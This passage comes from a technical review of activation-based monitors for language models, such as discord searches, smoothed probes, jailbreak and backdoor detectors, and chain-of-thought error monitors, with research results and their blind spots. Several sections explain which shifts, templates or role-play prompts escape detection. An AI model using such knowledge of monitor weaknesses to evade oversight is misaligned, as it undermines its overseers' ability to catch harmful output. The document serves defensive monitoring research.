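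The case for window scores is clearest when values appear in an unusual order. In the earlier series of 1s and 3s, the per-token scores are all identical, so neither the individual scores nor their average over a window would reveal the double 3.

Activations complicate this example because each one also reflects earlier tokens. If ordinary words appear in a strange order, a single activation may already represent the strangeness, and token surprise will probably rise as well. A window can reveal an odd order of activations that each look normal, but it is unclear how often attacks or failures produce such an order.

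All these figures come from idealised data with bell-shaped variation and a window that exactly covers the anomaly. They show how the scores differ but not how accurate any of them would be on a real model.

### The blind spot of z-normalisation

The standard discord search can also miss sustained shifts. It z-normalises each window, which removes constant offsets, so a shift of any size disappears from the windows it fills. Only windows that include the shift's start or end can reveal it.

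Suppose the reference library contains the alternating series 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3. A new series begins in the same way, then rises by 8 and stays there:

1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 9 11 9 11 9 11 9 11

The table shows the distance from each kind of four-value window to its nearest match in the library. The middle column uses the zero-mean distance from *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), which subtracts each window's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

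| Window | Z-normalised distance | Zero-mean distance | Unnormalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 3 1 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 1 3 9 | 2.31 | 5.66 | 8 |
| 1 3 9 11 | 2.46 | 8 | 11.31 |
| 3 9 11 9 | 2.31 | 5.66 | 13.27 |
| 9 11 9 11 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The z-normalised search gives three high scores as the shift begins, then scores the rest of the shift as normal. The zero-mean distance keeps differences in amplitude, so it could detect a window whose values vary more than usual, but it also misses a constant shift after it begins.

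A gradual change may have no visible start. If a channel drifts by 2 standard deviations over 500 tokens, it moves by only about a quarter of a standard deviation within a 64-token window. After z-normalisation, this slope adds well under 1 to a squared distance that averages 128 between unrelated windows. The search would also miss a shift already present at the first token, as might happen if a jailbreak template opened the prompt.

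Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this loss could matter. Within a typical cluster, safe and unsafe examples activated almost the same features, with an overlap of at least 94% on every model, and differed mainly in how strongly those features were active. The measurements come from single tokens, so they don't show how long the difference lasts. If it persists through a window, z-normalisation would remove much of the signal that Chen and colleagues' detectors use.

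### Leaving the windows unnormalised

The obvious fix is to compare the original values without z-normalising them. *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions* (Akbarinia and Cloez, 2019) shows a series with an anomaly near position 500 that disappears from the z-normalised profile but stands out in the unnormalised one. Unnormalised distance also works on constant windows, where z-normalisation would divide by zero.

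The repair does not slow the search. The algorithm computes each squared distance by updating the previous one, much as STOMP does with dot products. In Akbarinia and Cloez's tests, it ran several times faster than SCRIMP++, a leading algorithm for the z-normalised profile.

The search cannot recognise the same shape at a different level or size. If a harmless change of topic moves a channel up by 2, every later window may score high. Channels with large values would also dominate the total. The massive activations described earlier are an extreme case, since one unmatched value of 400 adds about 160,000 to the squared distance. The operator would have to remove those values, then rescale each channel once, using its mean and standard deviation in the reference library. Unlike z-normalising each window separately, this preserves shifts away from normal traffic.

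Lan and colleagues found a related problem in computer-system data. With unnormalised distance, windows with large swings tended to score high and hide anomalies in quieter windows. They therefore divided each window's distance by a sum of distances for neighbouring data, so that a small distance stands out if those around it are smaller still. For a language model, this might bring back part of the blind spot, because the neighbouring distances would also be high during a long shift and the ratio could return to normal.

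The search should also use a reference library, because two shifted passages in one conversation could match each other, and then neither would stand out (the "twin freak" problem). Even with a library, the earlier calculation applies, and a small shift that an average would detect easily may barely change the nearest-neighbor distance.

### The control for a fair test

A discord detector could beat an unsmoothed per-token score simply because it combines more tokens. To show that the search itself helps, researchers would need to compare the detector with per-token scores smoothed over the same window. For each conversation, they would average the scores in every run of m tokens and keep the highest average.

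Smoothing is already an established technique for supervised monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and predicts harm at every token. During training, the researchers averaged the predictions over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not get a whole exchange flagged. In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, smoothing reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. Combining it with a training method that gave more weight to confident predictions of harm worked best.

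In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running one:

new average = γ × current score + (1 − γ) × old average

where γ controls how quickly old scores fade. This requires storing one number per conversation, whereas a discord search may need gigabytes of reference activations. A discord search would have to be noticeably more accurate to justify the difference.

Averaging over the whole text, as the basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does, would be too weak a control, because a discord search could beat it just by scoring a shorter stretch. If a shift of 0.5 standard deviations lasts for 64 of 1,000 independent tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 1 for the overall average, compared with 4 for an average over the affected tokens.

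Researchers should also compute the Mahalanobis distance of the averaged activations. This can detect a steady shift better than averaging the per-token distances, because random variation cancels before the squaring. With 64 independent tokens and a shift in one of 20 components, the squared distance of the averaged activation rises by about 2.5 standard deviations, while the average of the squared distances rises by about 0.3.

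The comparison should hold everything else constant, including the layer, the channels, the normal data and the false positive rate. If the discord search still performs better, shuffling the token activations within each window, in both the library and the new traffic, would show whether order is the reason. Smoothed per-token scores would stay the same because an average does not depend on order, but the discord search should lose any advantage that came from order.

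## Detecting jailbreaks from activation trajectories

Several recent jailbreak detectors follow a model's activations across tokens or layers. Each shares a feature with a discord search, such as a sliding window, a comparison with normal data or a nearest-neighbour distance, though none looks for discords. Their results show what kind of signal a jailbreak leaves in the activations and whether a discord search could detect it.

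### Drift during the reply

A jailbreak prompt can disguise a harmful request as fiction or role play, but a model that complies still has to write the harmful content. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks were often much like those for harmless requests. During the reply, they moved away from the activations for harmless instructions and towards those for openly harmful ones. In Vicuna-7B the move began almost immediately, while in Llama-2-7B it took more than 37 tokens.

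The researchers built a detector, TrajGuard, that measures this drift. It needs 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions as reference data, so it is not unsupervised. For each group, they reduced the activations at eight layers to 64 principal components and computed their mean and covariance. They chose the layers using a separate set of jailbreaks.

TrajGuard scores each token of a reply by subtracting its Mahalanobis distance to the harmful group from its distance to the harmless group, so the score rises as the reply moves from the harmless group towards the harmful one. It averages the score over the last 8 tokens, ignoring extreme values, and over the eight layers. It then smooths this average with a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and uses the model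 itself to decide, from the prompt and the partial reply, whether to stop.

The researchers used 12 jailbreak methods on four models, starting from 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, read only the text of the prompt in this test.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
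| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% for TrajGuard, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. About 65% of attacks succeeded without a defence and about 5% with TrajGuard, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It was weakest against requests written in cipher, where it cut the success rate only from 29% to 14%. The results also depend on the model's second check, because the activation score alone would raise far more false alarms. Qwen3Guard stopped nearly as many attacks without access to activations, although it flagged more harmless prompts.

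For most attack methods, TrajGuard intervened after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. It took about 86 tokens for DeepInception, which hides the request in elaborate role play. Smoothing causes some of this delay. Even if the raw score jumped from zero to twice the threshold, the alarm would come about 10 tokens later. A discord search would probably be no faster, since a 20-token window that lies wholly within the reply has no score until the 20th token.

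The drift tends to last, so a discord search would need unnormalised windows and a reference library, as for any sustained shift. If that library held only normal traffic, the search would still lack one of the two distances TrajGuard uses. TrajGuard's score is a reply's distance from the harmless group minus its distance from the harmful group. Suppose a harmless reply is at distances 10 and 14 from these groups, and a jailbroken reply is at 12 and 9. The score rises from −4 to 3, but only 2 of those 7 points come from the distance to the harmless group, and the search would miss the other 5. In Liu and colleagues' plots for Llama-2-7B, attacks lie farther from the harmless group as well as closer to the harmful one, so distance from normal data may provide some of the signal by itself.

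### Whole trajectories compared with single tokens

TrajGuard's results do not show that following activations over many tokens works better than reading them at one. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, compared the two approaches on the same prompts. Doda started with a probe that reads the activation at the prompt's last token, and trained it on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested it on 900 jailbreaks, made by putting harmful requests into jailbreak templates, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

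The probe caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests but far fewer of the same requests inside templates. Doda found the original request word for word in 279 of the missed jailbreaks across three models. In all 279, the probe gave a high score to tokens within the request but a low score to the prompt's last token. A score above 0.5 counts as harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score fell from 0.998 at the request's highest-scoring token to 0.174 at the end of the prompt.

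Scoring each prompt by its highest score at any token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. Doda then tried hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moves between a few states, each with its own typical range of activations. Doda trained one model on harmful prompts and another on harmless ones, then scored each new prompt based on which model fitted it better. Each cell below gives the share of jailbreaks flagged, then the share of XSTest prompts flagged.

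| Model | Last token | Highest token | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% / 23.0% | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% / 32.5% | 100% / 100% | 97.0% / 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% / 36.0% | 100% / 100% | 97.0% / 6.0% |

This is good evidence that reading more than the last token helps, but not that token order matters. A hidden Markov model's score is similar to an average of per-token scores, and order affects it only through the probabilities of moving between states, of which each of Doda's models had only two. The shuffling test described earlier would show how much order contributed. The type of classifier also changed between the two tests, though making the original probe up to 16 times wider did not reliably help.

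Prompt length may also explain some of the improvement. Jailbreak templates make prompts longer, and longer prompts tended to get higher trajectory scores in most of Doda's tests. Among XSTest prompts on OLMo3-7B, the correlation was 0.48.

Discord searches also report a maximum, so they may fail in the same way as the highest-token score. Raising the threshold would not have fixed the probe, because on Llama-3.1-8B the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998 out of a possible 1. Unnormalised distances have no such upper limit, so a discord search may have more room to raise its threshold. That threshold would still have to be based on the highest score in each harmless conversation, not on the scores of typical windows.

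*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) tests more directly whether order matters. It applies the logit lens to three models, converting middle-layer activations to next-token probabilities as if they came from the final layer. The entropy of these probabilities at every token forms a series for each prompt, which the paper summarises in ways that either use or ignore its order.

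Suppose the entropy at four tokens is 5, 4, 4.5 and 3 bits. The mean is about 4.1 bits, whatever the order. Kendall's tau compares every pair of tokens, adding 1 if the later value is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower, then divides by the number of pairs. Here one pair rises and five fall, so tau is −4/6, or −0.67. Reversing the series changes tau to 0.67. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the expected direction. Two of the three steps go down, so the monotonicity for a downward trend is 0.67.

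The table gives the AUROC for separating harmful requests in one collection, AdvBench, from ordinary chat prompts.

| Measure | Uses order | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | No | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's tau | Yes | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | Yes | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Order clearly helped on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen the evidence is mixed, because the mean did better than tau but worse than monotonicity. The researchers had to learn the expected direction from separate data, and it was down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma. Most of their harmful prompts were standard benchmark requests, and they did not check whether the models complied.

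The result reversed with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which imitate the style of harmful requests. Average AUROC for monotonicity fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than guessing. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. A discord search on the same entropy series would probably have the same weakness.

Tests of TrajGuard's settings on Vicuna-7B also support looking at more than one token. Lengthening the window from 4 to 8 to 12 tokens cut the share of successful attacks from 7% to 5% to 3%, and false positives fell as well. Requiring only one token above the threshold, instead of three in a row, let fewer attacks through (2%), but false positives on XSTest rose by 8.9 percentage points instead of 1.5. These gains support smoothed per-token scores, but not discords specifically.

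### Detection from clean examples alone

TrajGuard and Doda's models both learned from harmful examples. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* needs only 200 clean examples, so its results better indicate what a reference library of normal traffic could achieve. It takes the change in the last prompt token's vector between layers, scales each channel of that change by its usual variation, and combines the results across layers. The range in the table covers four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

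| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| DAN, a well-known role-play template | 92–100% |
| GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string to the request | 65.5–99% |
| Softer role play | 62–100% |
| Harmful requests with no disguise | 27–92% |
| Instructions hidden in emails or coding questions | 100% |
| Malicious code hidden in coding questions | 43–100% |

The researchers aimed to flag 10% of clean inputs, but the false positive rate was 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 12.5% to 15.7% in tests on backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. In the backdoor tests, the detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered attacks, depending on the model. These averages leave out two cases in which the model also misbehaved on clean inputs and detection mostly failed.

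On Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged only 27% of undisguised harmful requests, not far above its false-positive rate, compared with at least 92% of DAN prompts. It was apparently reacting more to the role play than to the harmful request inside it. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of undisguised requests, which the researchers take as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. But these requests might also stand out because the 200 clean examples contained few like them.

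A discord search with a library of normal prompts would probably behave similarly. It might catch strange templates but miss a plainly worded harmful request, and it might flag elaborate but harmless role play. Its library would also have to match the work the model does, since general instructions were inadequate calibration data for the email and coding tests. The library would need far more than 200 examples, because a nearest-neighbour search needs a close match for each normal window, whereas this detector only estimates averages and spreads.

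Jailbreaks caused the most unusual jumps in roughly the first six layers, hidden instructions in the middle layers, and backdoors mostly in later layers, though the exact position varied between models. A discord search at one middle layer might therefore miss some attacks that are visible in other layers.

Labelled examples still improved detection. LLMScan, a detector trained separately on each attack, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on three of the four models tested. Its average lead over the clean-data method was 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan also took at least 65 times as much computation per prompt.

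### When a jailbreak has harmless neighbours

A discord search can miss a jailbreak if its activations are close to those of normal traffic. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found that this similarity may be part of how jailbreaks work. They followed the last prompt token through the layers and recorded which stored examples were nearest to it. With one attack, AutoDAN, jailbreaks were closer to harmful prompts in the middle layers, then moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. The researchers attribute this to the jailbreak masking the harmful intent, so that the model treats the request as one it should answer.

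Their detector uses neighbour ranks instead of distances. At every layer, it sorts 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt. If the two nearest are harmful and the third is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3. Over four layers, a typical harmless request might have ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1, and a jailbreak 1, 6, 9 and 2. The actual system averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts instead of using only the nearest. An isolation forest learns normal rank sequences and flags unusual ones, scoring each sequence by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

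The detector's AUROC, averaged over ten attacks, was between 0.923 and 0.953 on the four models tested. It caught 93% of GCG attacks at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1%, and only 19% at 0.1%. The jailbreaks started from AdvBench requests, and some of the harmful reference prompts came from the same collection, which could have made the task easier. However, replacing the harmful references with prompts from another collection gave broadly similar results on Llama-2-7B.

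The choice of harmless references mattered more than their number. With one set of harmful prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.818 to 0.929 depending on the source of the harmless prompts. Increasing each group from 200 to 800 prompts raised the average AUROC on three attacks from 0.838 to 0.938, but the average was slightly lower with 1,200 or 1,600.

This success does not carry over directly to discords, because the ranks depend on harmful reference prompts. Suppose a jailbreak and a harmless request are each at distance 5 from their nearest harmless neighbour. If ten harmful prompts are closer than that to the jailbreak, its nearest harmless neighbour has rank 11, but a discord search over normal traffic gives both prompts a score of 5. An operator could add harmful prompts without collecting any jailbreaks, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the system would then rely on labelled examples.

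In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small study from Dartmouth College, Xu added optimised strings to 800 harmful requests and sent them to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which complied with only 47. For each reply, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens, which discards their order, and measured the average distance to the five nearest stored replies of each type.

Harmful replies were, on average, 2.911 from the nearest refusals and 2.976 from the nearest stored harmful replies. Harmless replies were 2.897 from their own nearest neighbours. A library of normal traffic should contain both harmless replies and refusals. With such a library, harmful replies would have had neighbours about as close as harmless replies did, so a threshold on that distance would have been almost useless for telling the two apart.

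If the library left out refusals and held only harmless replies, a search might flag refusals more readily than harmful replies. Xu also calculated the ratio of the squared distance between each pair of groups to the spread within them. It was 0.568 for refusals and harmless replies but only 0.253 for harmful and harmless replies.

Xu's detector did better by subtracting one distance from another, much as TrajGuard does. Its score, the distance to refusals minus the distance to harmful replies, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.960. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that it caught 13 of the 14 harmful test replies but also flagged 27 of the 226 refusals. All these numbers are uncertain because there were so few harmful replies and only one very small model. The first eight tokens may also be too early to judge a reply, since most of Liu and colleagues' alarms came later.

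The differences that jailbreaks cause may also be small. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) arranged each layer's activations in a three-dimensional table of prompts, tokens and channels, then split the table into 20 patterns, each with a weight for every prompt, token position and channel. A classifier that used the prompt weights separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in eight models. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for both kinds of prompt, and the differences were in particular places. If only a few channels differ, a search for anomalies in a few channels would have a better chance than one that adds up the distances across all channels.

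They also used these patterns to choose layers for the model to skip. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, skipping those layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers. The 78 includes jailbreaks that got garbled replies, so it is not a detection rate. Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play prompts that kept repeating their instructions. Such repetition could also defeat a self-join on a single prompt.

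A discord search seems better suited to jailbreaks with strange wording than to fluent ones. Zhang and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.96 on GCG, which adds odd strings, and 0.91 on PAP, which uses persuasion in ordinary language. The gap might be larger for a search with no harmful references. Odd wording does not guarantee detection, however, since the layer-jump detector missed about a third of GCG prompts on Llama-3-8B. To detect templates that users copy, a discord search would also need a library that does not contain them. Attackers who know how any of these detectors works may be able to evade it.

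The most promising place to look for fluent jailbreaks is probably the reply, after about the first 20 tokens. By then a compliant model may be giving specific harmful instructions, and a library of normal replies should contain few close matches. However, a harmful answer about chemistry may share most of its vocabulary and structure with a harmless one. Researchers could use stored replies to test whether the harmful answer's windows lie farther from their nearest neighbours than those of an unusual but innocent chemistry answer.

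## Detecting unusual reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that can run to thousands of tokens. This reasoning is unusual if the model takes a wrong step, such as a sign error in a calculation, or drops one strategy and tries another. The written reasoning may also not match the computation that produced the answer, as when harmless-looking reasoning leads to a harmful reply. Researchers have used activations to look for wrong answers, wrong steps and mismatched reasoning, but they have not used discords to do so.

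### Why long chains suit a window search

A 300-token prompt has 281 windows of 20 tokens, while a 10,000-token chain of thought has 9,981. Each window in the chain of thought therefore has many more possible matches within the same conversation.

Reasoning also tends to return to the same kinds of step. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) clusters steps by their activations and interprets each cluster as a function, such as framing the problem, checking an intermediate result or retrieving a fact. This is weak evidence by itself, because a clustering algorithm will find clusters in almost any data. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It labelled the steps that Qwen3-8B wrote for maths competition problems and found that some only repeated material that later steps covered again.

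Fang and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour score on the steps' activations. It picked out some irrelevant steps but could not separate repetitive steps from informative ones, because the two were too similar. A discord search would probably share this weakness.

A change of strategy may be easier to find, but only if it is rare. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models reasoning as switching between a few lasting states, each with its own pattern of change from sentence to sentence. If that model is right, a window that spans a common switch, such as from calculating to checking, should have many close matches, while one that spans a rare switch, such as from solving a problem to looking for the answer key, might have none.

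### REMA and the distance to correct answers

REMA is the method in reasoning research most similar to a discord search. In *REMA*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) had models answer benchmark questions and sorted the answers into correct and wrong. At each layer, they averaged an answer's activations over all its tokens to get one vector. The answer's score is the average distance from that vector to those of the five nearest correct answers. If those neighbours are at distances 24, 26, 29, 30 and 31, the score is 28. Correct answers are scored the same way, except that an answer does not count as its own neighbour.

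The main results cover 27 combinations of model and task, using models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. Wrong answers were farther from the correct ones in every combination, by 21% to 41% on text questions and 25% to 73% on questions about images. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average distance was 33.4 for Qwen3 4B's wrong answers and 25.2 for its correct ones.

If the distances follow bell curves with equal spread, the test statistics for GSM8K imply an AUROC of roughly 0.74 to 0.88 for sorting individual answers, which these averages do not show. The distance would then be a useful but imprecise signal.

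Some of the difference may also come from formatting. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. By this standard, Qwen3 4B got only 22.3% of the GSM8K problems right, which is suspiciously low. Some answers marked wrong may have been right but in an unexpected format. They also conclude that errors deviate more on harder tasks, but they report a correlation of 0.598 between accuracy and relative distance, which means the gap tended to be larger on tasks where the models did well.

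REMA also identifies the layer at which a wrong answer diverges, defined as the first layer where its distance is more than two standard deviations above the average for correct answers. If correct answers average 25 with a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 33. The layer varied widely between models and between tasks, so the results do not support choosing any one layer for a monitor. The method also does not show where in the text the error occurs, because the averaging discards the order of the tokens.

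The larger obstacle for an unsupervised monitor is that REMA requires labels showing which stored answers are correct. On the text tasks, the models got only 10% to 26% of questions right by exact match. Without labels to filter them, most stored answers would be wrong, so a new wrong answer could easily have close neighbours among them.

In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, Hou, Li and You (2026) gave a small reasoning model the correct answers to 300 maths problems, asked it for concise solutions, and drew a boundary around the activations of those solutions' steps. When the model reasoned without the answers, chains that ended in a wrong answer lay farther from this region on average. Distance also rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.50), which may explain part of the difference. The steps outside the region were often loops or redundant checks.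 Comparing activations with a library of concise reasoning might therefore reveal a loop that a self-join would miss.

### Where correct and incorrect solutions part

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked activations from one step of a solution to the next. They used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on examples of reasoning. They prompted each model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and recorded the activation just before each label.

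Each step number had its own region of the activation space. On GSM8K, a linear classifier could tell Step 1 from the other steps with more than 99% accuracy at every layer, and later steps were also easy to identify in deeper layers. At their best layers, classifiers trained on GSM8K were still at least 85% accurate on harder maths problems and general-knowledge questions.

A solution passes through each numbered region only once, so in a self-join its fifth step may look isolated just because it is the fifth. A library of complete solutions would contain other fifth steps to compare it with.

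Activations moved almost the same distance between the first two labels for correct and incorrect solutions, about 170 units in the instruction-trained model. The last move, to the point just before the answer, averaged 115 units for correct solutions and 102 for incorrect ones. Errors therefore appeared as smaller movements rather than sudden jumps away from normal reasoning.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K, averaged over layers.

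| Activations used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change from Step 1 to Step 2 | 0.63 |
| Position just before the answer | 0.81 |
| That position plus the last change | 0.83 |

At the best layer, the last method reached an AUROC of 0.87 in one run and averaged 0.85 over three. Counting the steps gave only 0.65, and balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions barely changed the result, so length does not explain the method's score. But the path added only 0.02 to the score from the final position alone. The classifier also transferred poorly, falling from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, to 0.64 on general-knowledge questions, and to 0.60 on GSM8K when the prompt didn't prescribe a format.

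Other models may show signs of an error much earlier. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step alone, 98% of the full-chain figure. In Qwen2.5-3B, correct and incorrect chains were farthest apart at the first step, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gap grew as the chain went on. An operator therefore could not safely search only the end of the reasoning.

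### Whether trajectories beat single positions

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the reply would be harmful. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, while probes that used the highest value of each internal feature across all tokens averaged 0.925.

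Last-token readings were also very unstable, with the estimated probability of harm changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Combining tokens clearly helps, but keeping the highest values ignores their order, so this result supports simple pooling as much as trajectories.

The researchers then tested whether how the probe's output changed over time added useful information. They computed features such as the output's trend, volatility and last value, and trained a second classifier on them. The pooled probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The new features raised the AUROC in all 34, by an average of 0.217, but gave little or no gain where the pooled probe was already strong.

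Some of this gain may come from the labelled examples that the second classifier also learned from, rather than from the trajectory's shape. On one safety test, the pooled probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, and reversing its ranking would have raised that to 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802. The most useful features for detecting harm described where the output settled, such as its last value, rather than how it got there.

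Volatility mattered more for predicting wrong answers in maths. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out one category of problems at a time, trajectory features raised the AUROC by 0.063 on average and helped in 38 of 49 cases. For the five Qwen and Llama models, these features did not help when the classifier was transferred between GSM8K and MATH, a larger collection of harder problems.

In the same study, 3% to 12% of cases combined safe-looking reasoning with a harmful reply, depending on the model and the test. At a false positive rate of 5%, the pooled probe and the trajectory classifier each caught roughly 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them. Both were trained on labelled examples, whereas a discord search without labels would depend on the activations in these cases being rare as well as different.

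In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked for individual wrong steps. They averaged the activations within each step and measured the step's position, its speed and acceleration relative to earlier steps, and whether the direction of movement had changed. The "teacher" detector uses these features but requires labels showing which steps are correct, even when it scores a new solution. The "student" detector, a neural network trained partly to imitate the teacher, requires only the activations. The table gives the AUROC for identifying wrong steps.

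| Test set | Teacher | Student | Linear probe on single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 |

The student beat the single-step probe on all four, but it is also a more flexible classifier and uses the whole solution, including later steps. The comparison does not show how much the movement features contributed. The teacher's results are even less relevant to a real monitor because the teacher measures each solution relative to the average of that solution's correct steps. If a solution has only one correct step, that step's distance is always zero.

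The student also failed on models left out of its training. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on the model used for training and between 0.33 and 0.59 on the others. On datasets left out of training, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63.

In the teacher's projection, 84% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41% of the steps that followed. This is encouraging for discords because, in sensor data, the matrix profile was best at detecting brief excursions of this kind. However, Alvarez and Baheri used labels to choose a projection that separates errors from correct steps, and a discord search would not have those labels.

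### A test without training

The experiment closest to a discord search gave a much weaker result. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each solution from many points and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. In some solutions, this success rate fell to 10% or less and never recovered, and a monitor would ideally detect the step where that drop happened.

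Using a method that required no training, the researchers measured how far each step's activation was from the steps of correct solutions to the same problem. The best of four distance measures found the decisive step with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.56. A step's position in the chain gave 0.63 to 0.74, because decisive steps tend to come late. A probe trained to find the decisive step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the chain.

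This result is not conclusive. Each step had at least 400 tokens but contributed an activation from only one position, which could easily miss a brief error. The positions were also misaligned, and in about half of the chains the activation used for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are approximate too, because they rest on 4 to 16 restarts at each point tested. Still, the reference data came from correct solutions to the same problem, which is better than most monitors would have, so finding errors by distance alone looks difficult.

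### Common mistakes and rare insights

A discord search finds rare steps, but wrong steps are often common. Suppose a library holds 1,000 solutions to similar problems, and 200 of them fail to reverse an inequality after dividing by a negative number. A new solution with the same mistake has 200 potential close matches, so it will probably score low. A correct solution that uses a clever substitution found nowhere in the library could easily be the discord.

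Removing the wrong solutions from the library, as REMA does, might expose the common mistake, but it would not lower the clever solution's score. The operator would also need to know which solutions were wrong.

Some mistakes may be hard to distinguish from correct reasoning even with labels. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave 81% of the wrong solutions that had a decisive step a score of at least 0.5, meaning "probably correct".

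Discords therefore seem more useful for flagging reasoning that someone should read than for detecting incorrect reasoning. They might pick out an abrupt digression or an unfamiliar plan, which an operator may want to know about even if the final answer is right.

### When steps differ in length

A reasoning step may be a sentence of 10 tokens or a paragraph of 400, so a 20-token window would cover two of the short steps or a small part of the long one. Searching several window lengths helps only partly, because two versions of the same step can also differ in length.

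Dynamic time warping is a distance measure that lets one point in a series match several consecutive points in another. In the earlier example, one extra token put the windows 1 3 1 3 1 3 and 1 3 3 1 3 1 at a distance of 4. With time warping, the first 3 in the first window can match both adjacent 3s in the second, and the remaining values line up until the end, where a 3 has to match a 1, so the distance falls to 2.

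Warping can also remove the anomaly. The double 3 was the only unusual feature of the 14-number series used earlier, and with warping, 1 3 3 1 perfectly matches an ordinary 1 3 1. Warping could also hide an unusually long reasoning step. Because warping preserves the order of the points, it can't match two sentences that express the same idea with their clauses reversed. It is also slow, since a basic comparison of two 50-token windows fills a table of 2,500 entries.

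Dividing the chain into steps is probably better. The software would average the activations in each step, as Alvarez and Baheri do, and search windows of one or more steps. A long and a short version of the same check would each become one point, and their wording would matter less.

This requires a reliable way to find where each step begins. When Sun, Dong and colleagues gave the instruction-trained Llama model no formatting rules, it labelled its steps in 64.5% of responses. The other responses used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text. Splitting at sentences would work for most of these, but it would often cut one step into several.

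Averaging also makes short steps look more unusual. If tokens vary independently, an average over 10 tokens has about three times as much random variation as an average over 100, so short steps tend to lie farther from their neighbours. The operator could compare each step only with library steps of similar length.

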